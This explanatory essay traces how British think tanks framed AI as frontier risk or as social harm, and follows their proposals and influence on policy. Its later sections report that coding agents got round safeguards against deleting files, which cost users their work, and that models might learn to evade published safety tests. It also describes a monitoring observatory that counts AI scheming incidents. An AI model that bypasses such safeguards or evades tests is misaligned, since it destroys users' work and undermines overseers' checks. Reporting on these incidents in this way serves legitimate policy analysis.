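# British think tanks and the framing of AI as frontier risk or social harm

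## The four institutes and what they disagree about

Since 2021 four British policy institutes have sought the attention of the same few ministers and given them different accounts of what kind of problem artificial intelligence (AI) is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has warned of catastrophes. The Tony Blair Institute has argued that the state should be able to build, test and use the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute and many researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, have concentrated on the harm that AI systems already do and who is accountable for it.

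In 2023 the people warning of an AI catastrophe seemed to have won the argument. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created a state body to test the most advanced models and hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Why did their warning reach him when others did not? Did his interest disadvantage the people who worried about discrimination or surveillance? And why, despite this attention, had Parliament still passed no AI law by December 2026? The answers lie partly in the arguments and partly in the money and access behind them, so it helps to know what sort of organisations the four institutes are.

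### Two think tanks, a foundation's institute and a national institute

The Alan Turing Institute is the oldest of the four. According to The Conversation's profile page, *Alan Turing Institute*, five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of science, created it in 2015 as a national institute for data science. It added AI to its remit in 2017 on a government recommendation, according to the same page. The institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, according to its *Privacy Policy*, which means it has no shareholders and its members guarantee its debts up to a fixed sum. *The Alan Turing Institute*, a page by UKRI, the public body to which EPSRC belongs, lists goals including research, training, an informed public conversation, and impartial advice to government, industry and civil society.

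That breadth has since become a liability. A panel reviewing the institute for its funder recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and judged the institute's value for money not yet satisfactory, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that reviewers saw "positive progress" on this by late November 2026.

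Tony Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, registered his institute on 1 December 2016. Its founding statement did not mention AI and gave its purpose as making globalisation work for all, by relieving poverty, fostering religious tolerance and advancing peace (Tony Blair Institute, 2016). It too is a company limited by guarantee and does not distribute profits, and Blair is its only subscribing member. It had 221 staff by September 2018, according to its *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2017* (2018), and averaged 786 in 2024. By then its theme had changed. The central thesis of its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) is that the 20th-century model of government no longer works and that leaders must rebuild the state around technology. Though people usually call it a think tank, it is also a large adviser to governments, with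 a presence in more than 40 countries.

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. Its eight partners included the Royal Society, the trade body techUK and the Turing Institute, another of the four institutes discussed here. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes its mission as ensuring that data and AI work for people and society, with the benefits justly shared. It considers what kind of society people want before it considers the technology. On its *Our funders* page, it calls itself a "non-academic research institute" and stresses its independence from government, universities and business.

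The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the youngest of the four and by far the smallest. Its legal entity, also a company limited by guarantee, dates from 11 November 2019. *Alpenglow Group Limited*, an entry in Endole's business directory, puts it in the "micro" class, with a turnover below £1 million. The founders complained that urgent business always displaces important business for ministers. The centre has an office in Whitehall and offers officials "extra hands" for the important work that gets neglected. It names as influences the academic study of existential risk, private-sector risk management, concern for the victims of disasters, and some of the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the problems on which extra effort would do the most good.

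These differences between types of organisation affect what each institute can argue. A think tank with one subject can press the same message for years. A national institute that owes everyone impartial advice would find that hard, and its funder can tell it to change course, as the Turing's funder has done.

### One hospital, several problems

A frame is an account of an issue that sets out what the problem is, who causes it and what to do about it. A hospital can serve as an example. The health service already uses AI to help radiologists with X-rays and to help clinicians read brain scans more quickly, according to a 2023 House of Lords Library briefing. Suppose one hospital goes further and buys a system that reads scans, drafts letters and suggests which patients should go to the front of the queue, and that the supplier built it on a general-purpose model from a large American company.

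Someone who shares the Ada Lovelace Institute's frame would look at the patient at the back of the queue. They would ask whether the system misses disease more often in some groups than in others, whether anyone told patients that software was ranking them, and whether patients can challenge the ranking. On this view, the hospital, the supplier and the regulator that let them go ahead all share responsibility, and ministers should give regulators legal powers and patients a route to redress.

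The Blair Institute focuses on a different patient, one in the next county whose tumour nobody spotted because her hospital had no such system. It blames government, which keeps its records in incompatible databases, employs too few engineers and buys software badly. Its remedy is state capacity, meaning that a government has the staff, computing power and organisation to carry out its aims. That would include people who can test the product before it reaches a ward.

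An analyst at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would focus on the underlying model rather than the ward where it is used. If hundreds of hospitals and the electricity grid come to rely on the same model, one fault can disrupt them all at once. A model that summarises medical papers for a doctor might also help somebody engineer a pathogen. The analyst would therefore hold the developer mainly responsible, rather than the hospital, along with a government that has no emergency plan. The analyst would want ministers to ensure that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, and to prepare for failures that testing doesn't prevent.

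The Turing Institute's work does not fit a single frame. A researcher on regulation might well ask whether the medical regulator employs anyone able to assess the system, while a colleague in defence research might ask whether a hostile state could tamper with it.

A minister could accept all of these accounts at once, since none refutes another, but would still have to choose what to do first. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable or decades away will see pre-release testing as a distraction from patients already waiting for care, while someone who thinks it fairly likely within ten years will find it odd to use the only available bill for appeals procedures. People also disagree about where harm comes from. If it comes mostly from how a hospital uses a system, the medical regulator is the right body to act, but if it comes from what the underlying model can do, that regulator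 never deals with the company that built it. The Blair Institute's frame also includes the harm from *not* using AI, which the other two tend to leave out.

### Frontier AI, extreme risk and present harms

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government adopted the term in 2023 and defined it, for its summit, as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition is relative, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI without changing. In October 2023, according to the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the term covered mainly very large neural networks, which only a few companies had the resources to build.

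Unlike that definition, the related phrase "frontier AI regulation", which spread in the same year, refers to danger. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains it as the regulation of models whose capabilities, for instance in cyber or biological attack, could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Proponents argued that because the best models needed enormous computing power, a government could confine its rules to a handful of them and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied that such rules would concentrate power and target speculative risks. Anderljung helped to write the 2023 paper from which the explanation comes, so this is a sympathetic account. It is easy to slip from one sense of "frontier" to the other, but doing so assumes that the most capable models are the most dangerous, a claim that needs an argument.

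An extreme risk is a risk of global catastrophe or worse. Existential risks are the small subset that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience uses Covid-19 as its example of an extreme risk, and the pandemic never threatened humanity's survival. A reader who finds extinction by AI far-fetched can therefore still accept much of the Centre's case.

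Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful decisions, surveillance and deception. In practice, they are hard to separate from extreme risks. The House of Lords Library reproduced a futurist's list of fifteen risks that begins with opaque models and bias and ends with existential risk. Many of the risks in between, including security, the concentration of power and the manipulation of opinion, could fit either category.

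Misuse is one such case. A developer has to decide what its model should do for a malicious user, whether that is a fraudster cloning a voice or a terrorist seeking help with a virus, though the stakes differ by orders of magnitude. Disinformation is another, since the Centre counts AI-driven threats to democracies among extreme risks, while people who study present harms have long treated deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) as part of their field. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) notes that the risks in the government's own papers for the Bletchley summit also ranged widely, from threats to human existence to deepfakes that erode trust in digital information.

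The two sides come closest on company accountability. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* lists incentives for managing AI risks among the institute's objectives for 2025–28. The Centre's remit includes unethical uses of AI and its wider effects on the economy and society, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum. Both want the firms that build models to be accountable for them, but they disagree about which failures those firms should answer for first.

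### British policy before the contest

Prominent people were warning that AI could cause a catastrophe well before Whitehall took an interest. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger. Parliament was more concerned with other problems. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined robotics and AI, expressed concern about biased systems, and concluded that further study should come before regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that its members had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks and opportunities to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature": algorithmic bias, data protection, and the dominance of a few large technology companies.

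The same committee advised against a general AI law and thought existing regulators were best placed to act, each in its own sector. The government agreed. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, treat that reply as the first national position on governing AI. The position held with little change for five years. Ministers also set up an advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose name suggests the priorities of the time.

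Ethics and bias dominated the discussion but did not produce strong protections. The data protection authority published a guide to auditing AI, but Roberts and colleagues point out that the equalities regulator, which one would expect to lead on discrimination, issued no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021. Extreme risk received no stronger protections. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, spoke to the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 promised to make Britain an AI superpower, discussed bias, transparency and jobs at length, and left catastrophic risk to a section near the end that proposed future work. In July 2022 ministers told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". That year researchers at the Turing Institute found that the regulators lacked AI expertise,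 coordinated poorly and were short of resources.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak took office. His government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. It chose to look at the context in which people use AI, "rather than target specific technologies". It gave existing regulators no new enforcement powers but five principles to apply: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means of contesting decisions. Ministers might later add a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but they set no date. A central team would keep a register of risks and scan for new ones. The government wrote that specific regulation of foundation models "would be premature" and might stifle innovation. It did promise to make large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, a core part of its monitoring, as the law firm Walker Morris (2023)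 told its clients.

There was a respectable case for the British approach. A system that helps with high-risk medical decisions needs closer scrutiny than one that schedules deliveries, and a medical regulator knows more about medical systems than a general AI authority would. Guidance is also quicker to revise than a statute. Roberts and colleagues (two of the six worked at the Turing Institute) credit the approach with both advantages. But they add that guidance protects people only as well as the law beneath it, and they thought the approach weakest for general-purpose systems used across sectors.

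At the imaginary hospital, the medical regulator could apply the white paper's five principles to the scanning tool, and the data protection authority could look at the patient records, but nobody was responsible for the model the tool ran on. The government conceded that it was not yet clear how to divide responsibility along the chain from developer to user. This gap left a patient with a grievance no better placed than before and the developer entirely outside the system.

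Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee of 2018, told the House that the plan amounted to "toothless exhortation" by regulators, with nothing for AI development where no regulator existed. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than users having to prove that they had been harmed. His demand arose from a fear about future models, but anyone concerned with present harms could also support it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was friendlier to the government. Its reply to the technology department's consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, welcomed the admission that foundation models might need their own rules, and noted how much had happened in AI since March.

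## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: extreme risk as a matter of national resilience

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been pressing ministers about extreme risks for almost two years by the time they conceded that foundation models might need rules of their own. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) took a subject discussed mostly by academics at Oxford and Cambridge and turned it into proposals for posts to fill and budget lines to approve.

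Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already written a book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. His co-authors had both worked in government. Angus Mercer, the Centre's chief executive, had been a speechwriter and head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, and had earlier helped run a public affairs consultancy, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge institute to which he was affiliated. Sophie Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Eight more people contributed, seven of them from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes.

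### The argument from Covid-19

Ord and colleagues published their report on 2 June 2021, as Britain was emerging from the pandemic, and began with the planning failures it had exposed. The government's latest National Risk Register had estimated that an emerging infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. Planners had prepared for influenza rather than a coronavirus, and their strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Ord and colleagues concluded that Whitehall was fairly good at listing risks but neglected those that were improbable or hard to estimate, and that nobody was responsible for checking whether a department's plans would work. They warned that if the government now prepared only for another natural pandemic, it would repeat the mistake of planning for the previous crisis.

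They wrote openly that public support for preparation would fade, as immunity fades after an infection, and they wanted to have a costed solution ready before it did. Political scientists call this a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide.

The Centre put the cost of Covid-19 at more than £300 billion in 2020 alone, based on the rise in the forecast deficit between March and November of that year. It compared this with proposals costing tens of millions. The recurring proposals with a stated cost total about £53 million a year, which would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another £300 billion disaster by about a fiftieth of a percentage point. Nobody can say whether a few dozen new officials would lower the chance by that much, or at all, which weakens an otherwise persuasive argument.

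Ord's own estimates are much more pessimistic. *Future Proof* gives only his total, a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. A companion paper, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021), breaks this down by threat. It puts unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, at about one in ten, which is more than half of the total. Engineered pandemics come next among the named threats at one in thirty, while nuclear war and climate change are each put at one in a thousand. Ord calls the figures rough, and they are judgements, since no existential catastrophe has ever happened from which to calculate a rate. Still, even if his estimate for AI were a hundred times too high, the corrected figure would match his estimate for nuclear war.

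The pandemic supports part of this case, because it showed that a government can overlook a danger that specialists have described to it. But it provides no evidence about how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

The term "extreme risk" also covers a wide range of harm. The centre's report gives the loss of a tenth of the human population as a rough scale for a global catastrophe, far beyond the toll of Covid-19. Sam Hilton, who wrote the report's chapter on risk management, set a much lower bar in his *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords committee, where he included events that could kill thousands. This breadth is useful because officials who plan for power cuts and philosophers who worry about extinction can support the same new office. But a minister can agree to manage extreme risks without accepting that AI might end humanity.

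### What the Centre asked for

The AI chapter of *Future Proof* is less apocalyptic than Ord's table. Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung, who worked for OpenAI, wrote it. The chapter divides the dangers into misuse, such as fabricated videos in politics; accidents, which matter more as AI enters vehicles and energy systems; and slower changes to society, such as entrenched discrimination, mass unemployment and the concentration of power. It discusses human-level AI only after these, citing a survey of scientists in which the median respondent expected it by 2040.

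The chapter therefore included present harms from the start. It made few recommendations about them because, it argued, policymakers already talked about bias, transparency and accountability, while very little money went into the full range of risks that worried safety researchers. Looking for neglected problems is a sensible way to decide where to spend an extra pound, and it is the part of effective altruism that the Centre openly borrows. But the chapter judged neglect partly by what policymakers talked about, and they can discuss a problem often without solving it for the people an algorithm has turned down.

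The priced proposals were modest, apart from the one for computing power:

| Area | Proposal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Track progress in AI research | £600,000 a year |
| AI | Bring technical experts into government and Parliament | £1.5 million a year |
| AI | Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £200,000 a year |
| Biosecurity | Make one body responsible for all biological threats | £1 million a year |
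| Biosecurity | Set up a council and a liaison officer to link bioscience with security | £1 million a year |
| Biosecurity | Offer a prize for software that identifies unknown pathogens from patients' samples | £3 million, once |
| Risk management | Create the "three lines of defence" | £8.3 million a year |
| Risk management | Employ a team to look for weaknesses in national plans | £800,000 a year |
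| Risk management | Regulate the safety of defence software | £5 million a year |
| Research | Give free computing power to AI safety research and socially useful AI | £35 million a year |

Other proposals were policy changes with no price attached. Ministers were to promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and to press other countries to make the same promise. The Ministry of Defence was to rewrite its definition of autonomous weapons, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent". No weapon in development could do that, so the definition covered nothing and made talks with other governments harder.

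The paper also proposed lowering the rate at which the Treasury discounts future costs and benefits. The rate is 3.5% a year, so harm worth £1 million thirty years from now counts as about £356,000 today. Part of that rate reflects a preference for having good things sooner, and the paper proposed setting that part at zero. The change would have favoured all long-term spending, on flood defences as well as AI.

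### Three lines of defence, with AI as the example

Large companies commonly divide risk management among the managers who run each business, a central office that checks on them, and auditors who check on both. Ord proposed copying this arrangement for extreme risks.

The first line of defence would consist of eight small "risk ownership units" inside government departments, covering subjects from biological security to the electricity grid. The AI unit would sit in the business department and employ three people: a head, one person to deal with the central risk office and one to deal with the rest of the department. Ord estimated that it would cost £260,000 a year. The unit would follow AI research, promote work on safety and find technical experts for government. The department's minister would be accountable for the risk.

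A chief risk officer would run the second line, a new Office of Risk Management with eleven staff, one of whom would cover AI. The officer could assign a risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for dealing with it. Ord wanted the third line to be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, with thirteen staff, again including one AI specialist. It would audit the government's preparations and send recommendations to the chief risk officer. Ord and colleagues added that the institute should answer to Parliament and be funded by an endowment, so that future spending reviews could not cut its funding.

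Suppose the AI unit learned that many hospitals and part of the electricity grid depended on one company's model. It would write a plan in case the model failed. The chief risk officer's AI official would ask whether the hospitals could work without it. If the health and business departments each thought the problem belonged to the other, the chief risk officer would decide. The institute's specialist might then run an exercise, discover that the backup system used the same model, and report it.

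The three lines would cost £4.12 million a year. Ord added £4.14 million for the first projects, more than half of it for AI.

The design addresses a real failing, since a danger that nobody is responsible for gets little attention. It is more doubtful that an official could hold ministers to account. In a company the chief risk officer can go to the board, but British ministers answer to Parliament. Ord saw this difficulty and wanted somebody very senior, with vocal political support, who would report to the chair of an oversight committee as well as to the cabinet secretary. The larger weakness, at least for AI, is that all three lines are inside the British state. A unit of three people might find out that a model was dangerous, but the design would give them no power to make an American developer disclose or change anything.

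### What government took up

*Future Proof* was well received, though its effects are harder to determine. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended it to leaders around the world, and its endorsers included Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat politicians.

Some apparent signs of the Centre's influence predate its proposals. In March 2021 the government's Integrated Review of security and foreign policy promised a resilience strategy that would cover improbable catastrophes. *Future Proof* quotes this promise and builds on it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee asked for a national biosecurity centre. The government had already declined to commit to one when the Centre made much the same request.

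The best evidence that the Centre may have influenced policy is a sentence in the National AI Strategy of September 2021. It stated that the government took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board and aims that conflict with ours. Three years earlier, a Lords committee had set such worries aside in favour of "mundane" ones. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues had asked the government to include extreme risks in the strategy, and the sentence's timing and vocabulary both fit the Centre's campaign. But Ord had separately advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, and researchers at several institutes used the same vocabulary, so officials could have picked it up without reading *Future Proof*. The sentence also imposed no obligations on anyone.

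The Centre has documented links to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), which the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning published in December 2021. The Lords had appointed the committee in October 2020, so the Centre did not bring it about. But two committee members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had endorsed *Future Proof*, and both had ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees co-founded. That institute submitted *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Whittlestone co-wrote, and Hilton submitted his own evidence. People linked to the Centre therefore took part in the inquiry and probably influenced it, though Rees needed little persuading.

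In its reply to the Lords, the UK government described a new strategy for managing risk across departments, led from within the Treasury. This sounds a little like Ord's central office, but the government traced the work to two other reviews, by Nigel Boardman and Francis Maude.

The Centre and its academic allies then cited the results. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a joint paper with the Centre and the Oxford institute, cites the Lords report and the National AI Strategy and refers readers to *Future Proof*. This is not improper, and most successful Westminster campaigns rely on allies who testify, endorse and quote one another, but it can make a small group of people look like a broad consensus. Ord and Dannreuther, writing for the Centre, welcomed the government's "new-found attention to extreme risks" but said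 that it still lacked a concrete plan.

The Centre did gain regular access. On 27 March 2023, two days before the AI white paper appeared, its head of risk management policy, James Ginns, gave evidence on national resilience to the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (*UK Resilience*, 2023). Lord Harris, another endorser of *Future Proof*, testified alongside him.

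The Centre's influence is harder to trace in later resilience policy. In a paper of July 2026, published a year after the Resilience Action Plan, the government blamed frontier AI for faster and larger cyberattacks, according to the regulatory news service MLex. The Centre had warned about AI and infrastructure for years, but the government could have noticed this from attacks on its own networks. On its website, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience claims fairly little credit for the government's progress, which it links to Covid-19 and the arrival of systems such as ChatGPT. It is more specific about personnel, saying that it helps to place experts in government, according to a cached copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki.

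### The authors, their employers and the Centre's money

Leung's career shows how close the Centre's circle was to power. Before joining OpenAI, she helped found the Oxford AI governance group where Anderljung worked, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. In June 2021 she was working at OpenAI while sitting on the Centre's board. She later became chief technology officer of AISI, the state body for testing advanced models. In August 2025 Keir Starmer made her his AI adviser as well. The UK Government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* gives her brief as unlocking the technology's benefits and preparing for its effects.

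Leung replaced Matt Clifford, Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. Clifford had known the Centre's work for years. About a week after *Future Proof* came out, he interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis for an episode of his podcast, also titled *Future Proof*. Leung and Anderljung both helped to write the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation.

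Few people in Britain had worked on the governance of advanced AI before 2023, and when the government wanted such people, several of those it found had written *Future Proof* or had ties to it. These links don't prove that the Centre got anyone appointed. Leung's experience would have qualified her for AISI even if the Centre had never existed.

A critic could draw a less comfortable conclusion from the fact that an employee of an AI company sat on the Centre's board and helped to write its recommendations on AI. None of those recommendations would have placed a duty on a commercial AI developer outside defence. They proposed monitoring, expertise and £35 million a year of publicly funded computing power. The biosecurity chapter, by contrast, recommended that gene-synthesis companies be required to screen orders for dangerous pathogens, through regulation if self-regulation fell short.

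The Centre has a good answer to this. The computing fund was meant to pay for open alternatives to commercial models and for outside scrutiny of the companies' systems, neither of which would obviously benefit OpenAI. Leung's two co-authors on the chapter worked at university institutes. And by 2025 the Centre wanted ministers to be able to give AI companies orders in an emergency, which an industry mouthpiece would be unlikely to request. A shared outlook explains the Centre's priorities better than a commercial interest does, but it can still limit what people notice, and none of the listed authors came from a group representing patients, workers or people harmed by automated decisions.

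The Centre calls itself independent and non-partisan, but its description of itself names no donors. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), AISI, a government body, pays for the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which counts cases of AI systems escaping their users' control. Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, is a former board member of the Centre. That is not evidence that Leung had a say in the grant, but both organisations have a stake in loss of control being a serious subject, which is a good reason to look closely at how the Centre counts cases.

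### Emergency powers and incident counts

The Centre's recent work partly fills the gap in the 2021 design. In September 2025 it published a report on AI emergencies, which Nathan Gevao summarised for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The Centre argued that ministers lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis, and it called the existing safeguards, which rely heavily on companies' voluntary promises, "imperfect and fragile". It modelled its proposals on Britain's approach to biological security. The government would obtain information about threats from frontier AI before they materialised, and government and companies would reduce known risks and rehearse their response together. Companies would have to report serious incidents. In an acute incident, ministers could demand information from a company, direct its actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model.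 The Centre wanted these powers in the government's planned AI bill.

If the model behind the hospitals and the grid began to fail, ministers could order its developer to explain the fault and act on it, whereas today they would largely have to ask. The power to restrict access needs more care than the others. Switching off a model that hospitals rely on could also hurt patients, and a British order might be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and servers are abroad. Rehearsals would at least show how serious those problems were.

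The Centre then published a paper on Britain's role in governing frontier AI in December 2025 and two on loss of control in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a cached copy of the Centre's page. One of the February papers introduced the Observatory. Its staff later set out the method and first results at length in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). They searched posts on X for screenshots and shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems, looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and for related behaviour. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they found 698 incidents. None was catastrophic, but in some, coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files and their users lost work.

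The monthly count rose almost fivefold over the period. Posts that merely discussed scheming rose by a factor of 1.7, so growing interest in the subject does not seem to explain the whole increase. Growing use might explain much of it, because more people running more agents will see more failures even if each agent behaves no worse. The count also includes disobedience without any concealment, and it depends on what users of one platform choose to post. The count is therefore better evidence that such behaviour happens outside the laboratory than of how common it is. The Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice the number for June, and called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

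The Centre's stated interests have widened since 2021. In 2023 it wrote a guide to AI risk, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, with CETaS, the Turing Institute's security researchers. When it proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents, it named failures in public services, bias in foundation models and harm from AI companions and therapists among the things ministers might miss, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. Its AI page now lists "chronic and societal" risks as a focus. But the four reports featured there from September 2025 to February 2026 all concern security incidents, frontier AI or loss of control, so the wider interests have yet to show in its main publications.

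The Centre's evidence has changed more than its subject. In 2021 it based its argument on the pandemic and a philosopher's probability estimates. By 2026 it could cite cases of people whose files an AI system had deleted. Researchers who study present harms have long relied on such cases, and a duty to report incidents would help them too.

Ministers have been slower to act. The House of Lords Library reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, has said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts". The 2021 National AI Strategy said that the government itself took the risk from artificial general intelligence seriously.

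## The Tony Blair Institute: a state able to build, test and use AI

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had focused on the plans that failed during Covid-19, but the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) focused more on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that secured Britain's vaccines. Blair and Hague called the taskforce the greatest success of the country's response, and thought it had succeeded because ministers exempted it from normal government processes. They wanted much more of the state to work like that.

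The institute sees the main danger as a British state too weak to shape or use AI. In its view, a more capable government could improve safety by testing dangerous models, and could also shorten hospital waits and pay benefits faster.

The case for state capacity is strong because officials can't write sensible rules for a model that none of them can examine, and they bargain badly with a company whose products they don't understand. People worried about engineered viruses and people worried about discrimination both need the government to employ staff who can work out how a system behaves and why. At the imaginary hospital, the same engineers might check the scan reader for missed tumours, test the model underneath it and tell the managers whether the price was fair. But having this capacity doesn't settle how the state should use it, and AI can speed up a government's wrong decisions as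 well as its right ones.

### Two reports in four months

William Hague led the Conservative Party in opposition for most of Blair's first term, so his joint report with Blair in February 2023 supported their claim to stand above party politics. The report covered science and technology in general and discussed AI alongside biotechnology and climate technology. It called for a "strategic state", probably smaller than today's, that would use technology to make public services cheaper and better.

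Blair and Hague wanted the government to buy general-purpose AI systems from a consortium of British firms and also to set up an elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. They argued that if public services came to run on such systems, relying entirely on outside suppliers would put national security and competitiveness at risk. Yet Britain had only 1.3% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy.

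In April 2023 the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to spend. The institute's next report, Blair and Hague's sequel, also called *A New National Purpose* (2023), came out on 13 June, too late to have inspired the Taskforce. Blair and Hague praised the government for creating the Taskforce and asked for it to have more money and freedom. This time the whole report was about AI, and they wanted leadership in AI to be the government's core priority for decades.

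Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote the report that the two politicians put their names to. James Phillips was a former Downing Street adviser, and the proposals show a close knowledge of what slows Whitehall down. They would have shielded the Taskforce from the Treasury's usual methods of assessing business cases, which require officials to know in advance what research will discover. The report also cites Phillips's newsletter twice. His career linked the government to the think tank, and he would have known whose agreement the proposals needed, but this doesn't show that anyone in Downing Street acted because he had asked.

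The most concrete request was for computing power. A government review had proposed 3,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, for British researchers. Blair and Hague thought this was about a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train a single model, and asked for 30,000. They also wanted an exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026. They put government spending on AI at £200 million to £300 million a year and said Britain needed sums on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway.

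Blair and Hague were just as dissatisfied with the people advising ministers. Official channels had missed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT made headlines, so they wanted to dissolve the AI Council, a committee of outside experts. The head of the Taskforce would report directly to the prime minister. The Turing Institute would give up its AI work and concentrate on subjects such as digital twins (computer models of physical things), and the money for that AI work would go to a new laboratory.

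They argued that the Turing had not kept Britain at the cutting edge, while Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, an open-source group, had made progress on fairly small budgets. The Turing's recent AI strategy also contained little or nothing about large language models. It was fair to criticise a national institute for missing the most important development in its field, but comparing the Turing with laboratories that build models ignores its duties to train researchers and advise the public sector.

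In place of the old advisers, Blair and Hague wanted the government to give priority to "meaningful input from leading global tech companies", because those companies employed most of the experts. In the same report, they warned that competition prevented these firms from putting safety first and that the firms' power might one day exceed the state's. They wanted a code of conduct for staff who moved between companies and government, to limit the industry's influence over its regulators, but insisted that the code must not be onerous. In the longer term, they wanted the state to employ its own experts.

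In mid-2023 the institute could still agree with people on both sides of the argument about risk, and its June report drew freely on the other institutes. In the acknowledgements it thanked Jess Whittlestone, by then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, three people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and three from DeepMind. The report took from the Centre the idea that researchers who wanted more public computing power should accept more scrutiny, and that suppliers of computing power should check their largest customers as banks do. Developers would report their largest training runs. The report also proposed compulsory labels for deepfakes and a database of unfair or unsafe uses of AI in the public sector.

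### Sentinel and AISI

The proposed laboratory had the placeholder name Sentinel. One of its three objectives was to find ways of examining and controlling advanced AI systems while working out how to regulate them. It would decide which tests to keep secret, because developers might train future models on published tests and those models might learn to evade scrutiny.

Another objective was to keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge of AI, so that they had a trusted source of advice. Sentinel might, for example, judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years and help to coordinate a slowdown. It was meant to understand the most capable models without making them more capable, unless safety improved too. Its last objective was to support different approaches to AI, especially ones that people could interpret and control more easily. Blair and Hague feared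 that companies would invest too much in large language models because these were the easiest to sell.

They saw regulation as a continuing research problem, because people kept finding new abilities in models that companies had already released. A regulator working from a fixed list of tests would soon fall behind, so the people who studied the models should help write the rules. Within five years, Sentinel was to become the core of an international regulator, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

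AISI, which grew out of the Taskforce that November, resembles part of this plan:

| | Sentinel, as proposed | AISI, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Test advanced models and learn to control them | Tests advanced models and researches safeguards |
| Access to models | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Regulation | The "brain" of a British and then an international regulator | Advises government but does not regulate |
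| Place in the state | A laboratory with unusual legal freedoms | Part of the technology department |
| Other kinds of AI | Funds alternatives to large language models | Concentrates on the models that companies build |
| Other countries | Could join a shared laboratory | Run their own institutes and cooperate |

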